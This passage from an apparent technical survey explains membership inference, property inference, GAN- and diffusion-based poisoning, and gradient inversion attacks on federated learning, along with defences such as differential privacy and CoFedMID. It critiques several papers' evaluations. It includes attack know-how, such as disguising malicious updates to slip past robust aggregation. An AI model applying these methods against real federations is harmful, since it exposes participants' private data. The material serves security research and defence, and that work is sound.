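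### Lower loss on training records

Training reduces a model's loss, a measure of its error, on its training examples, and a model with many parameters ends up fitting those examples more closely than new ones. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 95% for a training record and 60% for a similar new record. The usual classifier loss, minus the natural logarithm of that probability, is 0.05 for the training record and 0.51 for the new one.

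The simplest attack is a loss threshold, which Yeom and colleagues proposed in 2018. The attacker counts a record as a member of the training data if its loss is below the model's average training loss. This wrongly flags easy records that were not in the training data, because their loss is low anyway. It also misses difficult records whose loss is still fairly high after training.

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, allows for each record's difficulty. The attacker trains many *shadow models*, which imitate the target model, some with the record $x$ in their training data and some without it. It fits one distribution to the losses of each group, then compares how well the two distributions explain the target model's loss $\ell$:

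$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\ell \mid x \text{ in the training data})}{p(\ell \mid x \text{ not in the training data})}$$

Suppose a difficult record has an average loss of 0.4 in shadow models that trained on it and 2.0 in those that did not, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5. If its loss in the target model is 0.5 and the losses are normally distributed, the likelihood ratio is about 200, which is strong evidence of membership. An easy record might average 0.05 with training and 0.06 without, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for both. A loss of 0.05 would then give a ratio of about 1.06, which is almost no evidence. A loss threshold of 0.3 would have flagged the easy record as a member but not the difficult one.

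### Why accuracy can mislead

An attack's true-positive rate is the share of members it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 records, of which 100 are members. An attack with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40% flags 60 members and 360 non-members, so most of the records it flags are non-members. An attack with rates of 10% and 0.1% flags ten members and about one non-member, so a record it flags is very likely a member. Yet if tested on equal numbers of members and non-members, the first attack would be 60% accurate and the second only 55%. Researchers therefore increasingly report the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate.

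Duong, Gomez-Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning*, compared attacks on models that classify aerial and satellite images. They trained 32 models on random selections of the images and attacked each one using the other 31 as shadow models. With ten participants and plain averaging, an attack based on the model's confidence had an AUC of 0.64. (The AUC is the probability that an attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.) LiRA's AUC was only slightly higher, at 0.70, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found 7.6% of members, while the confidence attack found none. When Duong and colleagues pooled the images and trained a single model, LiRA found 8.7%, so keeping the data apart had reduced the leakage only a little.

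### What each position reveals

A participant can learn from successive global models that a record was in someone's data, but it cannot tell whose unless there is only one other participant or it has outside information.

The aggregator can test each participant's model separately. *Source inference* means finding out which participant owns a record. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) reports that a server running federated averaging can do this effectively without interfering with training. One way is to measure the record's loss on each returned model and choose the participant whose model has the lowest loss. The survey calls this server malicious, although it is only honest-but-curious.

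The aggregator and the participants both see many versions of the model, and participants train on the same records over many rounds. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) therefore divides attacks into update-based and trend-based ones. Trend-based attacks track how a record's loss or gradient changes during training.

### Passive attacks and gradient ascent

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, used gradients to infer membership. Training adjusts the parameters until the gradient of the loss on each training record is close to zero, but it does not reduce the gradient on other records in the same way. Their attacker computes a record's loss, its gradient for every layer and the model's internal outputs on several versions of the model, then feeds these to a neural network that estimates the probability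 that the record was in the training data.

For models trained in one place, the attack was more accurate with gradients than with outputs alone. On DenseNet, an image classifier, it was 74.3% accurate with gradients and, with outputs alone, 67.7% according to the results table or 54.5% according to the introduction. The attack was less accurate (64.3%) on ResNet, a smaller network with a similar gap between training and test accuracy. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to DenseNet's greater capacity to memorise, since it had 25.6 million parameters to ResNet's 1.7 million.

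An attacker can also interfere with training. In *gradient ascent*, it moves the parameters in the direction that increases the loss on the target record $(x, y)$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \gamma\, \nabla_w\, \ell(w; x, y)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the size of the step. A participant sends the altered parameters as its update, and an aggregator alters the model it distributes. If another participant holds the record, its next round of training sharply reduces the loss again. If nobody does, the loss stays high, and repeated attacks raise it further. The attacker watches which of the two happens.

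The table shows attack accuracy in federations of four participants, where guessing would give 50%. CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Data and model | Participant, passive | Participant, gradient ascent | Aggregator, passive | Aggregator, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 73.1% | 76.3% | 85.1% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 72.2% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 82.1% |
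| Texas100 hospital records | 62.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Purchase100 shopping records | 65.8% | 69.8% | 72.4% | 75.4% |

A passive attacker was 4 to 12 points more accurate as the aggregator than as a participant, while gradient ascent added only 3 to 4.5 points in either position. On the hospital records, a participant that interfered with training did no better than an aggregator that only observed. The aggregator can gain more by also withholding the other participants' updates from its target, which raised accuracy on AlexNet to 92.1%.

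The attack's accuracy depended more on when the aggregator observed training than on whether it interfered. The aggregator observed only five rounds in these tests. On AlexNet, its accuracy was 57.4% when those rounds came from the first 25 and 85.1% when they came from rounds 100 to 300, by which time the model had begun to memorise unusual examples. A federation that stopped training early would presumably leak much less.

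A participant's attack also weakens as the federation grows. On AlexNet, its accuracy fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five. (With four participants, the accuracy in this test was 76.7%, not the 73.1% in the table above.) Nasr and colleagues did not test larger federations, but the trend suggests that an attacker with one phone among thousands would learn very little this way.

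The attacker trained its neural network on CIFAR-100 using 15,000 records it already knew were in the training data, half as many as each participant held. This knowledge may not be essential, because a version of the attack that needed no known members scored at most about three points lower when tested on centrally trained models.

### Using the other participants as a comparison

LiRA needs shadow models, and an attacker may not have enough suitable data to train them. FedMIA avoids the need for them by having the aggregator compare participants with one another. Most participants do not hold the target record, so the aggregator can use their updates as examples of training without it. Suppose the record's loss on nine participants' models averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and its loss on the tenth is 1.4. That is three standard deviations below the average. If losses followed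 a bell curve, a loss that low would occur by chance about once in 740 times. The aggregator repeats the comparison over many rounds and combines the results.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *United We Defend*, tested two versions of FedMIA on CIFAR-100 with ten participants. The stronger version had an AUC of 0.82 and found 12.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Their tests also show that AUC and the share of members found can rank attacks differently. An attack that follows a record's loss over time had an AUC of 0.65 and found 10.5% of members at the same false-positive rate, while the newer FTA-L had an AUC of 0.80 and found 2.2%.

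FedMIA became far more effective when participants had different data. At the most uneven split that Bai and colleagues tried, it identified 76% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Some of this success may come from inferring which participant holds each kind of data, rather than from detecting individual records. If only one participant has many photographs of bicycles, an attacker can do well by attributing every bicycle photograph to that participant.

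### Property inference

An attacker may want to know something general about the training data, such as whether a participant's photographs include people wearing glasses. In 2019 Melis and colleagues showed that participants could infer such properties even when the properties were unrelated to the model's task. The attacker computes updates from its own data, some with the property and some without, trains a classifier to distinguish them, and applies it to changes in the global model. Ateniese and colleagues had earlier recovered facts such as speakers' accents from the parameters of simpler models. Differential privacy for single records offers little protection here, because a property shared by thousands of records remains after any one of them is removed. Melis and colleagues also inferred whether particular texts were in the training data from updates to the layer that represents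 words, since these updates reveal which words were in the batch. Nasr and colleagues object that this requires very small batches and an update after each one, whereas participants usually train for longer before sending an update.

### Poisoning in order to infer

Gradient ascent produces unusual updates, which a robust aggregation rule might discard. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents FedPoisonMIA, an attack designed to avoid this. The malicious participant gives its target records wrong labels and computes the gradient $g_{\text{attack}}$ that would train the model to predict those labels. If an honest participant holds a target record with its correct label, honest training makes the model classify the record correctly again, which the attacker takes as a sign of membership.

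To hide the attack, the participant adds a gradient from correctly labelled records:

$$g_{\text{malicious}} = \alpha\, g_{\text{attack}} + g_{\text{mask}}$$

The attacker chooses the masking records one at a time, then adjusts $\alpha$, to turn the malicious update as far as possible from the honest ones. Its angle to any honest update may not exceed the largest angle between two honest updates. The Min-Max attack uses the same idea with distances instead of angles. A filter may then discard an honest update as the outlier, which explains the "scapegoat" in the title.

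The table gives attack accuracy on Texas100 with plain averaging and similarly distributed data.

| Attack | 1 attacker among 10, sees honest updates | 10 attackers among 50, cannot see them |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 64.3% | 58.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 82.6% | 77.3% |
| AGREvader, an earlier disguised attack | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| FedPoisonMIA | 89.7% | 84.3% |

The main comparison, 89.7% against 64.3%, overstates what is new, because plain gradient ascent already reached 82.6%. The comparison also assumes that the attacker sees every honest participant's update, which a participant would not normally receive. Mo and colleagues tested attackers without that access and conclude that the attack is almost as effective. However, their test also raised the attackers' share of the federation from 10% to 20%, which probably made up for some of the lost information.

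The scoring also favors the attacker, because it reports accuracy in the attacker's best round, which a real attacker could not identify without knowing the answers. With 300 target records, guessing would average 50%, but the best of 800 independent rounds of guessing would reach about 59%. Guesses from successive models are not independent, so the real inflation is smaller. Even so, passive results of 58.7% and 64.3% are weak evidence of a leak, though luck could not explain FedPoisonMIA's results.

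Robust aggregation did not reliably protect against FedPoisonMIA. With one attacker among ten, the median reduced the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.3% to 75.3%, but on Texas100 accuracy rose from 89.7% to 91.3%. Mo and colleagues propose a rule that computes each update's average angle to all the others, discards the updates with the largest averages and takes the mean of the rest. It reduced accuracy to 80.3% on Texas100 and 71.3% on CIFAR-10, so the attack still worked. They also had the server add noise to the gradients, which barely changed accuracy on Texas100 (89.0%). They call this differential privacy, but they don't describe clipping the gradients, and noise without clipping does not guarantee differential privacy.

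### The limit that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, including the outcome that an attacker calls the record a member. Let $S$ be the set of trained models on which the attacker would do so. If the record was in the training data, the probability of getting a model in $S$ is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). The definition then gives

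$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

This holds for every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. The table shows the limit at a 1% false-positive rate, leaving out the tiny $\delta$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 10 | no useful limit |

At $\varepsilon = 10$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 22,000, so the formula limits the true-positive rate only when the false-positive rate is below about 1 in 22,000. Models trained at $\varepsilon = 10$ may still resist attacks in practice, because the noise blurs the difference between members and non-members, but experiments are needed to show this.

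### The NIST genomics exercise

NIST ran such an experiment in 2025, inviting teams to attack federated models trained on genetic data. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (De Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the entry that ranked first both without differential privacy and at the weaker of two privacy settings. Four participants trained models to predict the colour of soybean seed coats from 125,767 gene variants. NIST split the data into five parts and kept one out of training. With so many variants and so few plants, the models could easily memorise individual records.

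The attacker was the aggregator, colluding with one participant. It could submit records to each participant's model and see the predicted probabilities, but unlike a real aggregator, it could not inspect the parameters or updates. It knew which records belonged to its accomplice and had other records that it knew nobody had used. For each of 73 test records, it had to name the participant that had trained on that record or answer that none had.

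There was too little data for shadow models, so de Carvalho Bertoli combined weaker signals. Seven standard classifiers each estimated the probability of membership from a model's predictions. Their training labels were poor, since only 13 of the accomplice's 23 records labelled as members were members. A final classifier took the seven estimates and the record's loss, and learned from the accomplice's true labels how much weight to give each. The attacker then adjusted this classifier to the other participants using records that it knew were not theirs.

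In the table, the last column comes from a separate simulation of 50 federated rounds.

| Privacy setting | Correct answers out of 73 | Best other entry | Accuracy of the federated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 (53.4%) | 22 (30.1%) | about 93% |
| $\varepsilon = 200$ | 28 (38.4%) | 21 (28.8%) | 80–85% |
| $\varepsilon = 10$ | 18 (24.7%) | 20 (27.4%) | 16–47% |

Random guessing would have been right for about 26% of the records, or 19 of them. De Carvalho Bertoli likens the 53.4% to the 53–60% that strong attacks typically reach on standard datasets, but those attacks choose between only two answers, so guessing alone would be right 50% of the time. The leak from the unprotected models was therefore more serious than the comparison suggests.

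At $\varepsilon = 200$ the lead over the next entry was small enough to be chance, which de Carvalho Bertoli takes as support for the defence. A comparison with guessing is more relevant to the people whose data is at stake. Guessing would rarely give 28 correct answers instead of the expected 19 (a difference of about 2.4 standard deviations), so some information evidently still leaked. The drop from 39 also can't be attributed entirely to the noise, because the private models used a different optimiser and a different method of normalising their internal values.

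De Carvalho Bertoli also measured true-positive rates, using the accomplice's 13 members and 103 non-members. The other attack in this table is a version of LiRA that uses known non-members instead of shadow models to estimate the spread of losses.

| Privacy setting | False-positive limit | Combined attack | Adapted LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 6 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| None | 3% | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
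| $\varepsilon = 200$ | 1% | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| $\varepsilon = 200$ | 3% | 5 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| $\varepsilon = 10$ | 1% or 3% | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

An operator who tested the $\varepsilon = 200$ models only with LiRA would have thought them nearly safe, but the combined attack found about a third of the members. The zeros at $\varepsilon = 10$ are encouraging, but they are based on only 13 members. An attack that finds 20% of members on average would miss all 13 about one time in 18.

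The stronger setting also made the model close to useless. In the simulation, accuracy at $\varepsilon = 10$ ranged from 16% to 47% depending on how much local training participants did, while random guessing among the four colours would give 25%. The simulation exaggerates the danger in one respect, because each model trained for 100 passes over its local data, many more than participants normally make between rounds. Federations with more records per participant would need less noise relative to the signal, so they could lose less accuracy at the same $\varepsilon$.

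### A defence shared between participants

Bai and colleagues propose a different approach, CoFedMID, for participants who trust one another, such as hospitals under the same management. These participants form a coalition and limit how often each of them trains on any one record. In every round, each member trains only on certain classes, chosen so that the coalition covers every class. On CIFAR-100, a member starts with 50 of the 100 classes and ends with 20. To recover some accuracy, members bring back a few of the excluded records that help the model most and penalize overconfident predictions on them.

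Members also add noise that, like the masks in secure aggregation, cancels when the aggregator combines their updates. If member $k$ has weight $w_k$ in the average and draws random noise $\delta'_k$, it adds

$$\delta_k = \delta'_k - \frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j^2} \sum_j w_j \delta'_j$$

Suppose two members each have a weight of 0.5 and draw noise values of 0.3 and −0.1. The weighted sum of their noise is 0.1 and their weights total 1, so each subtracts 0.1 from its draw. They then add 0.2 and −0.2, which cancel. However, the noise covers only the last layers and is too small to hide an update completely.

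The table shows the AUC and, in brackets, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, on CIFAR-100 with ten participants. SeqMIA attacks the individual participants' models.

| Who uses the defence | FedMIA | SeqMIA | Change in model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.82 (12.4%) | 0.89 (10.6%) | accuracy is 46% |
| CoFedMID, two participants | 0.57 (3.1%) | 0.54 (0.1%) | −1 point |
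| CoFedMID, five participants | 0.51 (0.5%) | 0.59 (0.7%) | −3 points |
| CoFedMID, all ten | 0.54 (0.5%) | 0.69 (0.6%) | −4 points |
| Differentially private training, all ten | 0.53 (1.4%) | 0.98 (46.8%) | −16 points |

Differentially private training stopped FedMIA but not SeqMIA, and it reduced accuracy four times as much as CoFedMID did. The bound on true-positive rates can also be used to calculate a minimum $\varepsilon$ from an attack's success. An attack can find 46.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% only if $e^{\varepsilon}$ is at least about 468, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 6.1, assuming that the tested members and non-members were otherwise alike. The result is therefore not evidence against differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$, though training at that level would probably have reduced accuracy even more.

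CoFedMID has no comparable guarantee, so the evidence for its protection comes only from the attacks researchers have tried on it. Bai and colleagues tested an attacker who knows which participants belong to the coalition and attacks their combined model, where the noise has cancelled. For a coalition of two, FedMIA's AUC was 0.56 with the defence and 0.68 without it. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, FedMIA's true-positive rate was 5.5% with the defence and 1.5% without it, so the defence may have increased the risk to the most exposed records.

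## Attacks that use generative adversarial networks

An attacker can train a generative adversarial network (GAN) to imitate a victim's data without having any of it, whereas membership inference requires the attacker to already have the record being tested. Participants can also use GANs to make poisoned training data.

A GAN consists of a generator $G$, which turns random noise $z$ into a sample such as an image, and a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that a sample is real. The two train against each other on one objective, which the discriminator tries to raise and the generator tries to lower:

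$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

If the discriminator assigns real images a probability of 0.9 of being real and generated ones 0.2, the objective is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 = −0.33. If the generator improves until its images score 0.6, the objective falls to −1.02. In theory, training ends when generated images have the same distribution as real ones. The best discriminator then assigns every image a probability of 0.5, and the objective is −1.39.

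The generator can learn without real images because its only training signal is the discriminator's gradient, which indicates how to change an image to raise its score.

### The global model as discriminator

Training a discriminator normally requires real examples. In federated learning, the other participants train the global model to classify their own images, so an attacker can use that model as the discriminator. Each round, the attacker can copy the global model and train a generator to produce images that the copy assigns to a chosen class.

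The attack works best while the model is still learning. *Key Protected Classification for Collaborative Learning* (2019) explains that the generator and the classifier both start from scratch, so the classifier's gradients are useful to the generator early in training. A finished classifier can be confident about images unlike any in its training data. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) demonstrated this in *Deep Models Under the GAN* with a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. Model inversion, which adjusts an image until the finished classifier is confident about it, did not produce clear digits, but a GAN trained alongside the classifier did.

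### A participant that imitates another's data

Hitaj and colleagues used this idea to let one participant spy on another. Suppose the victim holds images of 3s and 1s, while the attacker holds only 1s and wants to know what the 3s look like. The model also has a label that no honest participant uses.

1. Everyone trains normally until the model reaches a set accuracy.
2. The victim downloads the model, trains it on its 3s and 1s, and uploads the result.
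3. The attacker downloads the model and trains a generator until a copy of the model classifies the generated images as 3s.
4. The attacker gives these images the spare label, trains the model on them along with its own data, and uploads the result.
5. The model now tends to confuse real 3s with the spare label. When the victim trains again, it corrects this by teaching the model what distinguishes real 3s from the imitations.

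The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 with the improved model. The false label gives the classifier a separate class for fake samples, which a discriminator needs, and the victim unknowingly does the rest of the discriminator's training.

Hitaj and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and on the AT&T dataset, which has 400 photographs of 40 people's faces. In the MNIST test, the victim held the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker held 5 to 9. The generator produced recognisable digits even when participants exchanged only 10% of the parameters. These digits began to appear when the model's accuracy reached about 80%. Without the false label, the images were noticeably less clear.

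In the largest test, 40 honest participants each held photographs of a different person, and the attacker had no data of its own. The generator still produced a recognisable image of the victim's face.

Hitaj and colleagues judged the generated images by eye. They displayed each generated digit next to the most similar training image, which makes the attack look more precise than it is. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so almost any well-formed 3 would have a close match.

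### Typical images of a class

The attack shows what a class looks like but does not recover particular records. Melis and colleagues point out in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) that the generated images resemble the training data only when all members of the class look alike. A generated 9 looks like any 9, and a generated face like any photograph of the same person. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that there is no evidence the attack can tell a training image from another image of the same class.

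The result can still be sensitive. Hitaj and colleagues give the example of a victim whose records all belong to cancer patients. The generator would produce fictitious patients, but all of them would have cancer. When they trained a GAN on about 6,000 varied photographs of horses from CIFAR-10, the generated images suggested only that the class contained animals, probably horses. That would be informative if the class had a meaningless label, but it would reveal little about any one photograph.

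To reveal a particular participant's data, the attack also requires that nobody else hold data from the same class. If two hospitals both have images of a disease, the generator imitates a mixture of them, and the attacker cannot tell which hospital a feature came from. *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2020) considers it less practical in federated learning to assume that one participant supplies an entire class. Face recognition is an exception, since each person's phone may hold most of the photographs of its owner. The paper also notes that training a GAN takes a lot of computing power.

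### Why noise on single records did not help

Hitaj and colleagues repeated the attack with record-level differential privacy, and the generator still worked. As with property inference, removing one record changes little, because a generator that learns a face from ten photographs would learn much the same face from nine. If each photograph has a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee for all ten together weakens to $\varepsilon = 10$.

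The experiment is weaker evidence than this argument. Participants used a privacy budget of 10 or 100 for each parameter they shared, and a budget of 10 would guarantee very little privacy even if it covered all the parameters together. When Hitaj and colleagues lowered the budget to 0.01 per parameter, both the generator and the model failed. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) also concludes that the attack works whenever the noise is low enough for the model to learn.

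Hitaj and colleagues suggest protecting each participant's whole dataset instead of single records, although they did not know how to build such a system. In their test with 40 faces, this protection would have prevented the model from learning to recognise anyone, because only one participant had images of each face. The protection makes more sense when many participants have examples of each class. Secure aggregation does not help, because the attacker needs only the global model.

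### The effect of averaging

In Hitaj and colleagues' experiments, participants took turns updating the model, so the attacker's false labels reached the victim almost undiluted. Federated averaging would weaken their effect, because with 20 equally weighted participants, the attacker's update makes up 5% of the average.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives*, tested the attack by Hitaj and colleagues on the AT&T face dataset with 20 participants and averaged updates. The generator did not converge, and the model's accuracy fell and varied sharply between rounds. They also object that the attacker must add an output to the shared model for the false label, which a participant normally cannot do. Hitaj and colleagues avoid this by letting participants declare their own labels in advance. However, Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing attack,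 and they do not report trying enlarged updates, which might have offset the dilution from averaging but would have made the attacker easier to spot.

*Mitigating Cross-client GANs-based Attack in Federated Learning* (2023) adapts the attack to federated learning and proposes a defence in which participants submit their own models to the server, which combines them by ensemble learning. A malicious participant can manipulate its own model but has much less control over the global one.

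### An aggregator that targets one participant

Wang and colleagues put the GAN on the aggregator's side. An aggregator that sees individual updates can find out what distinguishes one participant's data, even when other participants hold the same classes. Their attack, mGAN-AI, gives the discriminator three tasks: deciding whether an image is real, which class it belongs to, and whether it came from the victim. For the last task, a good discriminator $D_{\text{id}}$ makes the following quantity large:

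$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{victim}}}[\log D_{\text{id}}(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{other}}}[\log(1 - D_{\text{id}}(x))]$$

The aggregator has none of the participants' images, so it estimates some for each participant by searching for images that would have produced that participant's update (gradient matching). In each round, it also copies the victim's latest model, except the output layers, into the discriminator. It takes its examples of real images from the test set the federation uses to measure accuracy. The generator receives random noise, a class and an identity label, and learns to produce images of that class that look as if they came from the victim.

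In the passive version, the aggregator averages the updates correctly and runs the GAN separately. This aggregator is honest-but-curious, although Wang and colleagues call it malicious. In the active version, the aggregator isolates the victim from the other participants and sends it the discriminator in place of the global model. The victim then trains the discriminator directly on its private data. The aggregator doesn't need the identity task in this version, because the victim is the only participant.

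Wang and colleagues tested the passive version in federations of ten participants. On MNIST, each participant held 100 images from three random classes, and the victim's digits were rotated. The generator produced digits with the same rotation. On the AT&T faces, the victim held photographs of two people wearing glasses, while other participants had photographs of the same people without them. The generator produced clear images of both people with glasses, but its images of other people were badly distorted. The differences in both tests were easy to see, so the results do not show whether the attack can reproduce subtler ones.

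They then compared attacks by Inception Score, which uses an image classifier to rate how clear and varied a set of images is. The lowest possible score is 1.

| Images | Inception Score |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.55 |
| mGAN-AI, active | 1.61 |
| mGAN-AI, passive | 1.42 |
| Hitaj and colleagues' attack | 1.18 |
| Model inversion | 1.01 |

The active attack's images scored higher than the real photographs, so the score cannot measure how closely the images resemble the victim's data. The displayed images are better evidence of that resemblance, although some of their realism may come from the test set.

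The passive attack left the model's accuracy unchanged, while the active one lowered it slightly. Both require the aggregator to see the victim's updates separately, so secure aggregation would block them as described. The spying attack by a participant instead requires the victim to be the only one with examples of a particular class.

### Generated data as poison

A participant can use the same imitations to damage the model. In PoisonGAN, published in 2020, the attacker starts its discriminator from the global model, generates realistic examples and gives them false labels. This lets it flip the labels of classes for which it has little or no data. *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes PoisonGAN as a way of enlarging a dataset rather than an attack in itself, since the harm comes from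 the false labels.

Their own attack, VagueGAN, first published in 2023, keeps the labels correct and makes the images worse. The attacker trains a GAN on its own data before the federation starts, then replaces every real example with a blurred, noisy imitation. The objective includes a suppression factor $\kappa$ between 0 and 1:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_x[\log((1+\kappa)D(x))] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-(1+\kappa)D(G(z)))]$$

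Sun, Gao and colleagues argue that a larger $\kappa$ makes the imitations less faithful. They derive a generated distribution equal to $(1-\kappa)/(1+\kappa)$ times the real one, but this cannot be right because probabilities must add up to 1, and with their recommended $\kappa$ of 0.2 these would add up to two thirds. In theory, the factor only rescales the discriminator's optimal output and leaves the generator's target unchanged. The noise more likely comes from how training works in practice, including the decision to stop it before the generator fits the data well.

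Unlike label flipping, VagueGAN makes an attacker's successive models more alike than an honest participant's, because the attacker trains on similar generated images in every round. To detect this, the aggregator can reduce each model to two numbers and measure how widely a participant's models spread over several rounds. An unusually small spread suggests a GAN. The method requires at least one trusted participant for comparison, and Sun, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could evade it by varying the GAN's settings.

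### PoiCGAN

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PoiCGAN*, use a GAN to make the model mistake one class for another, such as one kind of steel defect for a different kind. They start from a conditional GAN, in which the generator and discriminator both receive a label along with the noise or image. The attacker trains the discriminator on three kinds of input:

- real images of the source class with the target class's label, which it should accept as real;
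- real images of other classes with their correct labels, which it should also accept;
- generated images with the target label, which it should reject as fake.

This discriminator accepts images generated for the target label only if they look like the source class, so the attacker gets mislabelled examples without a separate labelling step. With too little training, the images barely resemble the source class and the attack is weak, but too much training makes them nearly identical to real images, and the attack becomes ordinary label flipping. Liu and colleagues chose 200 training rounds for the GAN.

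The experiments with PoiCGAN used photographs of power-line faults (InsPLAD), steel defects (NEU-CLS) and material textures (Kylberg). Eight of the 20 participants were malicious, and ten participants trained in each round. From round 50 to round 200, the attackers trained only on poisoned data. With no defence, the model put an average of 83.97% of source-class images in the target class. According to the abstract, this success rate was 83.97% higher than that of earlier attacks, but the results section gives a difference of between 15.57 and 30.8 percentage points. Ordinary accuracy averaged 85.13%, about nine percentage points lower than without an attack.

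The next table shows the results when the aggregator used a defence. The RLR defence adjusts the learning rate in response to anomalous updates.

| Data and defence | Best earlier attack's success rate | PoiCGAN's success rate | Accuracy with PoiCGAN | Accuracy with no attack or defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsPLAD, FLAME | 13.0% | 56.5% | 86.2% | 88.4% |
| NEU-CLS, RLR | 55.0% | 70.0% | 77.3% | 94.4% |
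| Kylberg, Krum | 25.0% | 75.0% | 87.8% | 99.2% |

PoiCGAN clearly outperformed the three earlier attacks, but the test was lenient. Krum is designed for fewer than four attackers among ten participants, but random selection would put at least four attackers in a round about two thirds of the time. Liu and colleagues tried each defence on only one dataset. The InsPLAD success rates correspond to 13 and 3 images out of 23, so a few images could change them noticeably. On the steel defects, accuracy was 17 points lower than without an attack or defence, which an operator would probably notice.

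### Diffusion models and other learned priors

Diffusion models, an alternative to GANs, learn to remove noise from images in small steps, then create new images from pure noise. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to avoid the repetitiveness that makes VagueGAN detectable. The attacker trains the model on its own data and adds a "poisoning vector", random noise whose mean and spread control how much the generated images differ from real ones.

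A standard diffusion model takes about 1,000 steps, which is a lot of computation for a phone. PCDM adds more noise per step, so it needs fewer steps. If each step replaces about a tenth of the image's variance with noise, 48 steps are enough to remove almost all of the original image. The coarser process makes the results vaguer, which is useful for poisoning. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested seven attacks against eleven defences on five datasets and report that PCDM did more damage than earlier attacks while producing fewer anomalies.

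PCDM does not show that diffusion models have replaced GANs. PoiCGAN appeared in the same year, and PCDM concerns poisoning rather than spying. Diffusion models also don't need a discriminator, which is the role the global model can fill when an attacker trains a GAN. An attacker without examples of the victim's class would need another way to steer a diffusion model.

An aggregator that reconstructs images from updates can use either kind of model as a *learned prior*, meaning a source of knowledge about what realistic images look like. Wang and colleagues' gradient matching uses a simpler, hand-written prior that favours smooth images. With a generator trained on public photographs, the aggregator can search over the generator's input instead of over individual pixels:

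$$\min_z \lVert \Delta_k - \Delta(G(z)) \rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the participant's update and $\Delta(G(z))$ is the update that the generated image would produce. Every candidate is then a plausible image, which narrows the search. However, convincing details may come from the public photographs rather than from the victim's data.

### One tool with several uses

Hasan defines the class of "GAN-based" attacks by the tool they use, so it groups attacks that otherwise have little in common. Raj and colleagues instead discuss GANs under generating poisoned samples, separately from inference and reconstruction. The table compares four of the attacks.

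| Attack | Attacker | Goal | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitaj and colleagues | Participant | Learn what a class looks like | Only the victim holds the class |
| mGAN-AI | Aggregator | Imitate one participant's data | Individual updates are visible |
| VagueGAN | Participant | Lower overall accuracy | The aggregator does not notice the repetition |
| PoiCGAN | Participant | Make the model confuse two classes | The attacker has images of the source class |

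Only the first attack depends on participants holding distinct classes.

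## Aggregators that reconstruct data from the updates they receive

An honest-but-curious aggregator can sometimes recover a participant's training examples from a single update by using gradient inversion. Early experiments recovered small photographs almost pixel for pixel. Later tests showed that such recovery depends on conditions many federations do not meet.

### Dividing one gradient by another

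The simplest leak is in a fully connected layer, where every neuron takes a weighted sum of all the inputs. If a neuron has weights $w$ and bias $b$, it computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ from the input $x$. The chain rule gives the gradients of the loss $\ell$:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}$$

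The weight gradient is therefore the bias gradient times the input. If the input is (2, −1, 3) and the bias gradient is 0.4, the weight gradient is (0.8, −0.4, 1.2), and an aggregator that divides it by 0.4 recovers the input exactly. The division still works if the participant instead sends the change in its parameters after one training step, because the learning rate multiplies both changes and cancels.

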